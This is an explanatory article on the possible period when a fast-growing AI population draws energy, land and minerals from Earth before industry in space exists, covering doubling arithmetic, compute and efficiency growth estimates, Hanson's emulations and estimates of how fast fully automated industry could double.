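# The timing gap between AI population growth and industry in space

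## What is the gap between AI growth and industry in space?

The timing gap between AI growth and industry in space is a possible period in which a growing population of artificial intelligence (AI) systems would need increasing amounts of energy and material, nearly all of it from Earth. "AI population" means the number of AI workers running at once. Because AI systems are software, this population can grow as fast as computers become available to run more copies. Mines, power plants and factories beyond Earth barely exist, and building them takes rockets, machinery and time. In the meantime, an AI economy would use land, electricity and minerals that people also use.

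The timing gap usually comes up in answer to the reassuring claim that space holds far more energy and matter than Earth, so a growing AI population need not compete for what humans hold. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a version of this claim in a keynote speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*. He said that most resources lie outside our "thin film of biosphere" and that AIs will realise this, as humans did long ago. *The Limits to Growth Are Interplanetary* (Landau-Taylor, 2024) estimates that Earth makes up roughly 0.2% of the material orbiting the Sun and receives less than a billionth of the energy the Sun gives off. The economist Robin Hanson, in *We Colonize The Sun First*, expects energy to be the main attraction, along with cooling, because Earth has plenty of raw material and can recycle it, but energy can't be recycled.

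The claim is correct about quantities, but none of these quantities has a date. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay Bardi wrote with the AI system Claude, comes closest to addressing this problem. He expects AIs to end up mostly in orbit, where sunlight is continuous and about seven times the average at the best sites on the ground, and to leave most of Earth to people. He concedes that humans and AIs would first compete for land, which people need for crops and AIs would need for solar panels. He calls this competition "transient" but doesn't say how long it would last. Conditions don't fully return to normal afterwards, because the people at the end of his story live on a planet with little left to mine and may have to return to farming and to recycling old ruins.

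### The timing objection

How long "transient" lasts is the point of the timing objection, which has four premises:

1. The number of AIs can grow very fast, because a new AI worker is a copy of existing software plus a computer to run it.
2. Growth in numbers brings growth in resource use. The energy, land and material that the AIs and the industry serving them take up (their *resource footprint*) grows too.
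3. Industry in space starts from almost nothing, so it can supply amounts comparable to Earth's only later.
4. Until then, the added demand falls on Earth. This is the *interim demand*.

If all four hold, AIs and people can end up competing for energy, land and minerals even though space has a billion times more. This can happen even if the AIs aren't hostile. A company that would much rather run its AIs in orbit will still buy electricity on Earth if that is the only electricity for sale.

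Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, raises a different objection to the same reassuring claim. Earth blocks only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and he compares asking AIs to spare that light to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. The sum is trivial to the man, but that doesn't give him a reason to hand it over. This objection and the timing objection need separate answers. Yudkowsky's is about what very capable AIs would want, and it still applies once industry in space is complete. The timing objection is about the years before that, and it applies even to AIs that would gladly leave Earth alone in the end.

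Even people who are very optimistic about space can accept the timing objection. In February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, published a memo, signed by Musk, on its merger with his AI company. The memo's case for moving AI to space begins with demand on Earth. Scientific American reported that, according to the memo, solutions on the ground cannot meet AI's electricity demand "even in the near term" without hardship for communities and the environment. SpaceX sells the alternative, so the memo is weak evidence about how severe the hardship would be.

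The strength of the objection depends on how long the gap lasts and how much more Earth can supply. If space industry arrives two years after the demand does, or if Earth can supply much more than it does now without much harm, the interim demand could be hardly worth worrying about even if all four premises are true.

### How doubling works

Something grows exponentially when each year's increase is a fixed share of what is already there. Jones illustrates this with a bank account in *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center. If you deposit $100 at 5% annual interest, withdraw the interest each year and save it as cash, you have $350 after 50 years, compared with $1,147 if you leave the interest in the account.

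The *doubling time* is how long a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double. At 5% a year it is about 14 years. To find how many doublings it takes to grow by some factor N, ask how many times you must multiply 2 by itself to reach N. That number is the base-2 logarithm of N, or log₂(N):

time needed = doubling time × log₂(N)

Eightfold growth takes three doublings (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). A thousandfold increase takes about ten (2¹⁰ = 1,024), a millionfold increase about twenty, and a billionfold increase about thirty. The number of years each takes depends on the doubling time.

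| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about 1,000,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 9 months | 2.5-fold | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5 years | 1.15-fold | 50 years | 100 years |

If industry in space begins at a millionth of the size of industry on Earth, it starts about twenty doublings behind. It will stay at a millionth as long as the two double at the same speed. It can catch up only if it doubles faster or growth on Earth slows down.

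Sustained fast growth could reach even huge energy totals within decades. The Sun puts out about 2.2 billion times the energy that Earth intercepts, a difference of 31 doublings. Jones calculates that an economy already using all of Earth's sunlight would need 779 years to reach the Sun's full output at 2.8% annual growth, the rate of population growth on the American frontier. At one doubling a year, it would take 31 years. These calculations don't predict how fast the economy will grow, but they explain why some people expect the gap to be short.

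Older arguments about scarcity give some reason to be suspicious of the argument for a gap. Thomas Malthus predicted in 1798 that population would outrun food, because he assumed that population would double each generation while food grew only by a fixed amount. Jones cites a similar complaint by the economist Robert Solow about *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that forecast a collapse of the industrial economy. Solow argued that the book was biased toward that result because it let demand grow exponentially and technology only in steps. Landau-Taylor adds that the book's scenarios had copper running out in 1993 and aluminium in 2003, and that production of both has kept rising.

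It is easy to make the same mistake about AI by assuming that its population doubles every few months while everything Earth can supply stays fixed. The timing objection doesn't depend on that assumption. Supply on Earth and in space can both grow exponentially, and a gap still opens if they grow more slowly than demand or start from too little. The historical record is also less comforting than Landau-Taylor makes it sound, because demand used to grow slowly. By his count, there are eight people today for each one alive in Malthus's time, which is three doublings. Prospectors, plant breeders and engineers had more than two centuries to respond to those doublings, but would have had only three years if the population had doubled every year.

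### Watts, and three yardsticks

Energy is the easiest part of the footprint to compare across such different scales. A watt is a rate of energy use, equal to one joule per second. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts, and a petawatt (PW) is a thousand terawatts. Jones calculates that a person's food supplies about 121 watts, roughly what a bright incandescent light bulb uses.

Humanity now uses roughly 18 to 20 TW from all sources; Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* puts it at 20. Jones calculates that about 174,000 TW of sunlight reaches Earth, by multiplying the area of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun (about 127 million square kilometres) by the 1,367 watts that fall on each square metre. Earth reflects about 30% of this back into space and absorbs about 122,000 TW, according to The Roots of Progress, which uses figures from the UN's climate panel. Jones puts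 the Sun's total output at 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts.

| | Power | Multiple of present human use | Doublings from present human use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present human use | about 20 TW | 1 | 0 |
| Sunlight Earth absorbs | about 122,000 TW (122 PW) | about 6,000 | about 12.6 |
| The Sun's total output | about 385 billion PW | about 19 trillion | about 44 |

In the SpaceX memo, as quoted in TechRadar's *Elon Musk says a sentient sun built from a million satellites*, Musk wrote that a millionth of the Sun's energy is over a million times what civilisation uses. This is consistent with the figures above, which give a ratio of about 19 million.

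Nobody could divert all the sunlight Earth absorbs and leave the planet habitable, because forests, crops, winds and rain run on that energy. Energy use could still grow a lot before reaching that limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would multiply world energy use by 100. But a hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings, so growth could use it up in seven years or several decades, depending on the doubling time.

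### AIs, compute and industry

"AI growth" can mean growth in the number of AIs, the computers they run on, or the industry that builds and powers those computers. These grow at very different speeds, and much confusion about the timing gap comes from assuming that one grows as fast as another.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the *compute* for running AI models, meaning computing capacity in operations per second, grows about 2.5-fold a year. Each unit of compute also does more work over time, by their estimate roughly tenfold more each year, because developers find ways to run a model of a given ability with less compute. They cite the price of text from a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022 to about $0.04 less than three years later. Together, these two trends could make the AI population grow about 25-fold a year.

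At these rates, compute doubles about every nine months and the number of AIs about every two and a half months. After two years there would be 625 times as many AIs on 6.25 times as much compute. Anyone who assumed that energy use grows in proportion to the number of AIs would overestimate it by a factor of 100, and by more if chips also came to need less electricity per operation.

In the extreme case, the AI population grows without any new hardware. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a loop in which AI researchers improve the algorithms they run on, so that their number doubles while the number of chips stays constant. This growth needs no more land or power plants, so Premise 2 is false if it means that each doubling of AIs doubles the footprint. The number of AIs is also an unreliable measure of growth because, as MacAskill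 and Moorhouse point out, developers can use the same gains to make AIs smarter instead of more numerous.

Physical industry grows more slowly than the AI population. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that an economy in which machines did all the work could double its physical output about once a year. Chips and robots would be only a small share of that output. Most of it would be other machinery, materials, energy and factories, so an estimate that counted only data centres could miss most of the footprint.

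A version of premise 2 still holds. Chips and power plants are industrial products, so compute cannot outgrow industry for long, and once the efficiency gains run out, the number of AIs cannot outgrow compute. AI growth can also speed up industry. In Binder's account, physical production has always been limited because nobody can manufacture workers. A large AI population removes that limit, because AIs can design the factories and operate the robots in them. Copies of software may therefore use little energy themselves and still set off an expansion that uses a great deal. The footprint then grows at the pace of compute and industry, which is much slower than the growth in the number of AIs.

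Premise 1 depends on how fast AI numbers and compute can grow, which is the next question. Premise 2 depends partly on how fast automated industry on Earth could double. Premise 3 depends on how long self-replicating industry in space would take to grow, and on whether computers launched from Earth could help sooner. The remaining questions are about premise 4: how much energy, land and minerals Earth could supply, how long it would have to supply them, and whether anyone could hold demand back until industry in space is ready.

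## How fast can a population of AIs grow?

A trained AI model is a file. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, consists of about a trillion numbers, called weights, which fill about 500 gigabytes. A fast data-centre link can transfer that much in about ten seconds. Adding another copy of Kimi then requires only a computer to run it on, whereas raising and educating a human worker takes about twenty years.

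Many AI workers can share one copy of a model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 current Nvidia chips running the model Kimi can handle about 870 short requests at once, or about 130 requests three times as long, before extra requests stop adding to its output. Each session needs its own record of the work so far and its own share of the chips' time, so the number of AI workers depends much more on the available compute than on the number of copies.

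### The population formula

The number of AIs that can run at once is the compute available for running them divided by the compute each one needs:

N = C / c

The AI population, N, is the available compute, C, divided by the compute each worker needs, c. If C doubles, N doubles. If developers also learn to run the same worker on half the compute, N doubles again, to four times its original size. In general, if C grows by a factor of g in a year and c falls by a factor of e, N grows by a factor of g × e.

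Economists who model AI research also multiply physical compute by efficiency. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, does this to get the supply of automated researchers, and likens efficiency gains to population growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has an equivalent equation, in which "effective" compute for running AIs is raw compute times the efficiency of running them.

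*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on compute grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these factors multiply to 11.25-fold growth per year, which the paper rounds down to tenfold. After ten years of tenfold growth, there could be ten billion AIs for each one that can run today, which is more than the number of people.

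That last figure is doubtful because it assumes that spending grows 2.5-fold a year for ten years, or about 9,500-fold in total. AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so their annual spending would reach many times the size of the present world economy. Even without that growth in spending, Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of a fixed amount of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade.

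### Current growth rates

The best recent figures for C come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. These rates are for additions to the stock, and the total stock can grow faster or slower for a while. By an earlier Epoch AI count, which includes the 2023 surge, the total stock grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. If the additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

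Raw computing power is a poor guide to how many AIs the chips can run. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. ("Inference" means running a trained model, and an agent is a model that works through a task in many steps.) Memory accounts for at least part of the difference. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's weights and the record of its work so far. Their arithmetic units are often half idle while they wait for this data. Newer chips fetch data faster, so they can run more agents than their arithmetic speed suggests.

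An earlier projection, made by Epoch AI in May 2026, put future growth lower, at 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. It assumed that arithmetic speed becomes the limit in the long run.

The need per worker, c, is harder to measure, because companies publish their prices but not their compute use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) worked from prices instead. They collected the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming from April 2024 onwards, and found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips, and some from companies cutting their profit margins. To exclude the margin cuts, they looked only at open models, which anyone can host and which therefore sell at close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain of about threefold a year,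 which they attribute to better algorithms.

Genewein and colleagues still use that threefold figure as a conservative estimate for 2026. Other published numbers are higher, but most measure something else. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites 2- to 6-fold, mainly for the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. A model that takes less compute to train doesn't always take less to run. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the price of a given test score falls 13-fold a year. Using that number in the formula alongside growth in C would count cheaper chips twice.

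With 4.6-fold growth in capacity and a threefold fall in need, the AI population can grow 4.6 × 3 = 13.8-fold in a year. That is 3.8 doublings, or one every 3.2 months. This may slightly overstate growth, because Gundlach and colleagues obtained the threefold figure by subtraction. If new chips serve models better than their price and arithmetic speed suggest, part of that gain may be counted twice. Replacing 4.6 with the growth in raw computing power gives a more cautious estimate.

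| Growth in capacity per year | Fall in compute per AI | Growth in AI population per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (raw computing power) | none | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months |
| 4.6-fold (capacity to run agents) | none | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |
| 2.6-fold | 3-fold | 7.8-fold | 4 months |
| 4.6-fold | 3-fold | 13.8-fold | 3.2 months |

The rows with no fall in need matter because owners may want better workers rather than more of the same, and better models tend to use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score fell sharply, but the cost of testing a typical new model stayed flat or rose because new models are larger and reason at greater length. Zhu (2026) reaches a similar result in *The Price of Intelligence*, using 21,024 posted prices. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year, but the cost of a completed task stopped falling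 because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. If this continues, the number of frontier AIs will grow about as fast as capacity, and only the number of older, cheaper ones will grow 13.8-fold.

The number of agents that a given supply of chips can run depends heavily on the model. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component of AI chips. They estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027 and multiply by the number of agents per chip. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the result as 30 to 170 million frontier agents running at once. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent can work nights and weekends, so Li and Bye count each one as about four full-time employees, which makes the frontier agents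 equal to at least 140 million workers. This comparison covers only hours worked, and an hour of an agent's work can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

### Whether the growth could speed up by itself

AIs now do some of the research that makes AIs cheaper to run, so the threefold gain could itself accelerate. Tadepalli works out when it would, assuming a fixed number of chips and human researchers. If doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the AI workforce that the same chips can run, each round of research makes a larger next round possible, and progress accelerates. If the workforce less than doubles, it can't keep up with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress slows.

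His best estimate is that the workforce doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so the true value could be above or below 1. A second requirement is that AIs keep taking over a larger share of research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to humans hold up the rest. Tadepalli thinks recent progress is probably fast enough for that. When he simulates both requirements together, growth takes off in 49% of runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, however, cites tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which agents used more and more compute to speed up the training of a small language model. The results suggest that the feedback loop of AIs improving AI is still weak.

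Even if growth did take off, the AIs' own electricity use would barely change, because they would be running on the same chips.

### Why the footprint grows more slowly

Better software and better chips both reduce the watts that each AI needs, so growth in power use is a better measure of the footprint than growth in numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Epoch AI, 2025) covers more than 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs doubled each year. OpenAI grew faster. According to Epoch AI, its data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. In both cases, computing power per watt rose by between a quarter and a third each year. If efficiency improves at that rate across the whole industry, the 2.6-fold annual growth in the world's AI computing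 power means that power use roughly doubles each year.

Agents per watt can improve much faster than arithmetic per watt. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, replays recorded coding sessions on a machine and counts how many agents the machine can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports 61,400 for its GB300 system and 2,600 for the older H200, a 24-fold difference. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in promoting the newer system, but even a much smaller gain would be large. At 61,400 per megawatt, an agent draws about 16 watts, while a person gets 121 watts from food.

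The agents in that test ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro. By Stewart's figures, the same hardware runs 30 to 60 times fewer agents on Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models. If power use per agent rises in proportion, each Claude Fable 5 agent needs 500 to 1,000 watts.

If the number of AIs grew 13.8-fold each year, there would be about 2,600 times as many after three years. If power use doubled each year, it would grow eightfold over the same period. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in July 2026, about as much as New York state. Starting from 30 gigawatts, AI's power use would have to double 9.4 times to match what humanity now uses for everything. That would take a little over nine years if power use doubled annually, or about six if it tripled. Applying the population's growth rate to power use would wrongly give two and a half years. These are not forecasts,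 because power stations and chip factories may not keep up.

### Hanson's copied minds

Robin Hanson worked out what cheap copying would do to a labour market decades before companies could use AI agents. His 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* and his 2016 book *The Age of Em* are about emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains, detailed enough to do the jobs those humans could do. Nobody can make one yet, but much of his reasoning applies to any worker that is easy to copy.

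Suppose an em earns $50 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run. Anyone who makes another copy gains $45 an hour, but each copy competes with existing workers and lowers the wage a little. Copying remains profitable until the wage falls to $5. Malthus similarly expected human numbers to grow until wages bought only enough food to live on. For an em, subsistence means hardware, energy and cooling. A human population takes a generation to respond to high wages, while an em population can respond as soon as more computers are built.

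This part of the derivation is sound, but it assumes that anyone can obtain a worker to copy. Hanson argues that even if nearly everyone refuses to be copied, the few who accept can fill the whole labour market, and he expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand humans. With AI, the obstacle to copying is ownership. Only Anthropic decides how many copies of Claude run, and a company whose model has no close rival can charge more than running costs and sell less.

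Current prices fit this picture fairly well. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost, while OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models. If so, an AI that anyone may copy already brings in about what it costs to run, and one that a single company controls brings in about twice its running cost.

Hanson also expects the em economy to double about every month, but his evidence for this is thinner. The wage argument shows where wages end up but gives no growth rate, so he estimates one from history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years or so since the industrial revolution. The first change made growth about 250 times faster and the second about 67 times. If ems bring a third speedup of similar size, the doubling time would fall from 15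 years to between three weeks and three months.

A doubling time of one month is within that range. But the range comes from two past transitions, the first of which rests on very rough guesses about prehistoric populations, and no known law makes the next transition resemble them. In Hanson's own formal model, from his 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economy grows faster by "an order of magnitude or more". Growth ten times faster than now would mean a doubling every year and a half, which is close to Binder's estimate of about a year for a fully automated economy. Doubling every month would require growth 18 times faster still.

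Today's AI population can double in about three months mostly because each AI needs less computation and each chip serves more AIs. Hanson's one-month doubling time, by contrast, applies to the whole economy, including factories and power plants. If he is right, the economy's resource footprint on Earth could grow about a thousandfold in ten months.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up the Malthusian argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), he and the researcher Carl Shulman apply it to digital minds in general. They argue that population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime, and that digital minds could come to greatly outnumber people. They don't give a doubling time, but they say people can build hardware quickly as long as what it produces covers the cost of making it.

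### Whether owners would want that many

That condition is the weakest point in the argument that the number of AIs must grow. The formula N = C / c gives how many AIs could run, but owners pay for the chips and electricity, and they have no reason to run an AI that earns less than it costs.

Li and Bye give a sense of how much work the AIs would need. If only a fifth of the compute they project were serving paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. AI companies' revenues have been growing fivefold a year, but even at that pace they would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster or prices fall, there will be what Li and Bye call a glut of AI agents.

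Whether lower prices raise total compute use depends on how many more AIs customers hire. Suppose developers cut the compute per worker to a third and pass on the saving. If customers respond by hiring twice as many AIs, total compute use falls by a third. If they hire three times as many, it stays the same, and it grows only if they hire more than that. So far they seem to be hiring enough for it to grow, since spending on AI has risen steeply while the price of a given ability has collapsed. But some of the new spending must be for abilities that weren't available before at any price, so lower prices don't explain all of it.

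Demand also seems to be growing quickly. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens processed, both at Google and across all providers, was growing roughly tenfold a year, three times the growth in capacity for a fixed model. Anthropic had begun to cut customers' quotas at peak hours. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson, 2026) reports even faster growth among OpenAI's own researchers, though they are unusual customers because they work at the company that makes the product. The token counts also combine large and small models, so much of the growth could be in small models that need little compute. At the time of Epoch AI's estimate, the newest Nvidia chips could have processed all the world's tokens with a model the size of Kimi, provided that requests were no longer than the 25,000 tokens typical of a coding agent. Capacity fell far short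 only for requests of about 128,000 tokens.

A glut wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of AIs. Once a company has bought its chips, it gains by running them for anyone who will pay more than the electricity costs, so the first effect would be cheap AI labour. But companies would order fewer new chips, so weak demand would slow population growth after a delay, by slowing growth in C.

Hanson and Bostrom argue that voluntary restraint by owners would not stop the growth. A company that declines to run profitable AIs will lose customers to a rival that runs them. Over a longer period, selection favors owners who keep expanding, even if nearly everyone prefers restraint. Suppose 99% of AIs belong to owners who keep their numbers constant, and 1% belong to owners who reinvest and double their numbers every year. After seven years the second group is larger than the first, and after ten it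 makes up about 91% of all AIs. Only a constraint on every owner, such as a law on copying, prevents this.

The reply answers the objection from restraint, but not the one from demand. Selection favours owners who make profitable copies, but it can't make a copy profitable. In the example, the 1% can keep doubling only while someone will buy their AIs' work. Work on a screen may run short, because most of it eventually needs something from the physical world. For example, a drug needs a trial, and a factory design is worth little until someone builds the factory. A very large AI population would pay for itself most easily if AIs could also operate the machines that do the building. Their earnings could then buy more machines and chips, and demand would grow along with supply.

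## How fast could automated industry on Earth double?

Industry grows slowly today because every new factory needs people to work in it. A standard textbook formula gives an idea of how much this matters:

output = machines^(1/3) × workers^(2/3)

If a country doubles its machines but keeps the same number of workers, output rises by only 26%, because output grows with the cube root of the number of machines. Doubling both would double output, but the workforce grows slowly, so there is little point in building machines much faster than the workforce grows. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, according to Binder, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

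Robots that could do any physical job would change this, because factories could make the workers too. The robots would build and staff more factories, which would make more robots. The result would be an *industrial explosion*, meaning rapid growth of physical production without human labour.

Binder expects AI that can do all office work to manage physical work as well. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Machines controlled by human operators have long done skilled work. Remote manipulators, for example, have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s.

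### Two rough estimates of the first doubling

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to grow in three stages. In the first, AIs direct human workers, for instance by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. This could double each worker's output. Better management could also triple firms' output, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double the workforce. Together, these changes would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10. This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines do the building, because small things are faster to make. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the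 fastest that robots could double.

When robots first take over from people, they estimate a doubling time of about a year, and they get there in two ways.

One way to estimate the doubling time is to compare what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made nothing but more buildings and equipment, they would have needed about two years to double their stock. Automated factories could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar expect this gain to outweigh the cost of the robots. Better management by AIs could then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

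The other method is to work out how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive does $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would require building new factories within weeks, which would cost far more than building them at the normal pace. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because AIs would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

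The two estimates agree, but neither is strong evidence. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. The robot calculation uses today's wages, which would fall if there were hundreds of millions of robots. The factory calculation leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that supply the factories. It is right only if these suppliers need no more equipment per dollar of output than factories do, but power stations need much more.

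Growth could also speed up as manufacturers gain experience and robots become cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If robots initially double every year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. Robots would multiply about 500-fold in just over five years, instead of the nine years it would take at a constant rate.

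### Counting what every industry needs

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of four essays, includes the suppliers that the factory calculation leaves out. It uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and another agency compiles the answers into a table of what each industry uses, such as how many cents' worth of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars. The 2017 tables cover about 400 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. These methods have a decent record. For example, Leontief's 1945 projection of how much steel the US would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

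The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. This rate is called the *von Neumann growth rate*. A made-up economy with two industries, steel and machines, shows how to calculate it. Robots do all the work and count as machines.

- A machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year.
- A machine in a machine factory builds two new machines a year and uses 5 tonnes of steel for each.
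- A fifth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose there are 100 machines, half in steelworks and half in machine factories. The steelworks make 500 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the factories to build 100 machines. Twenty of these replace worn-out machines and 80 are extra, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.8 a year. Any other split gives slower growth. If 80 machines make steel and 20 build machines, the factories can build only 40 new machines a year and 600 tonnes of steel go unused. If the split is reversed, the steelworks make only enough steel for 40 new machines.

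New machines start work as soon as they are ready, so growth compounds continuously. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, it is a little over ten months.

With 400 industries, Binder solves the same problem using matrices:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists how much each industry produces. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and K is the buildings and equipment needed per unit of output. The remaining output, gKx, goes into new capacity. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which every industry's output can balance these uses.

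### Binder's growth rates

Binder assumes that robots and AIs can do every job but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. In his central case, a robot costs $30,000, and a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces more than a hundred workers. Factories run around the clock except for maintenance, as in a wartime mobilisation. The economy then grows at a continuous rate of 0.788 a year and doubles in about ten and a half months. If factories ran only as much as they do now, it would double in about 15 months. Binder finds similar growth rates for other rich countries.

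| Case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Robots and computing need ten times the resources | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Mines and wells need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Buildings wait six months before use, equipment about five weeks | 0.66 | 13 months |
| Costlier mining and delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Costlier mining, delays and some consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |
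| All energy from nuclear power, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| All energy from solar panels with four-hour batteries, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |

Delays slow growth because a half-built factory ties up steel and machinery that could otherwise be used to produce more. The waits in the table are averages because materials arrive throughout construction, so a building that takes a year to finish ties them up for about six months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If materials for buildings were tied up for two years on average, the central rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49.

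Costlier mining has a modest effect on the doubling time, and more than half of that effect comes from oil and gas. Consumption matters more. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Living standards could still rise, because the half that people consume would also double every 20 months.

The combined cases in the table probably understate how much switching away from fossil fuels would slow growth. Binder uses the doubled cost of mining to represent both poorer ores and a cleaner grid. That change alone lowers the growth rate only to 0.70 a year, but his solar case has a rate of 0.45. If delays and consumption slow the solar economy in the same proportion, its rate falls to about 0.2, a doubling every three and a half years. Binder also accepts that four hours of batteries are not enough for reliable solar power, and more storage would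 slow growth further. Cheaper panels and better production methods could offset some of this slowdown.

### Tasks that machines can't do

All these rates depend on full automation. That assumption may be a weak point, because better machines are of limited use when the tasks people still do slow down everything else. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate how productivity in US private business would have grown if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. About 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared.

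Binder replies that workers who lose other jobs can move to the tasks that remain. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and he expects AIs to learn the last tasks by then. He also points out that an economy can keep building machines without automating many jobs, such as babysitting or law.

His reply works if the remaining tasks are few and people can learn them quickly. A 20-fold increase is only 4.3 doublings, or about four years at his central rate. If people still had to do a quarter of the work, the supply of workers would limit growth after two doublings. Training could slow growth even earlier if the remaining tasks required a lot of skill, such as maintaining chip-making equipment.

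Vasco Grilo makes a related criticism in his repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Grilo thinks Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder mostly accepts this limit. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and grants that they may be right.

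### Whether chip production could keep up

Binder also assumes that any industry can expand if it gets enough investment. Advanced chips are the most likely exception. Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects ASML to be the main constraint on growth in AI compute by 2030.

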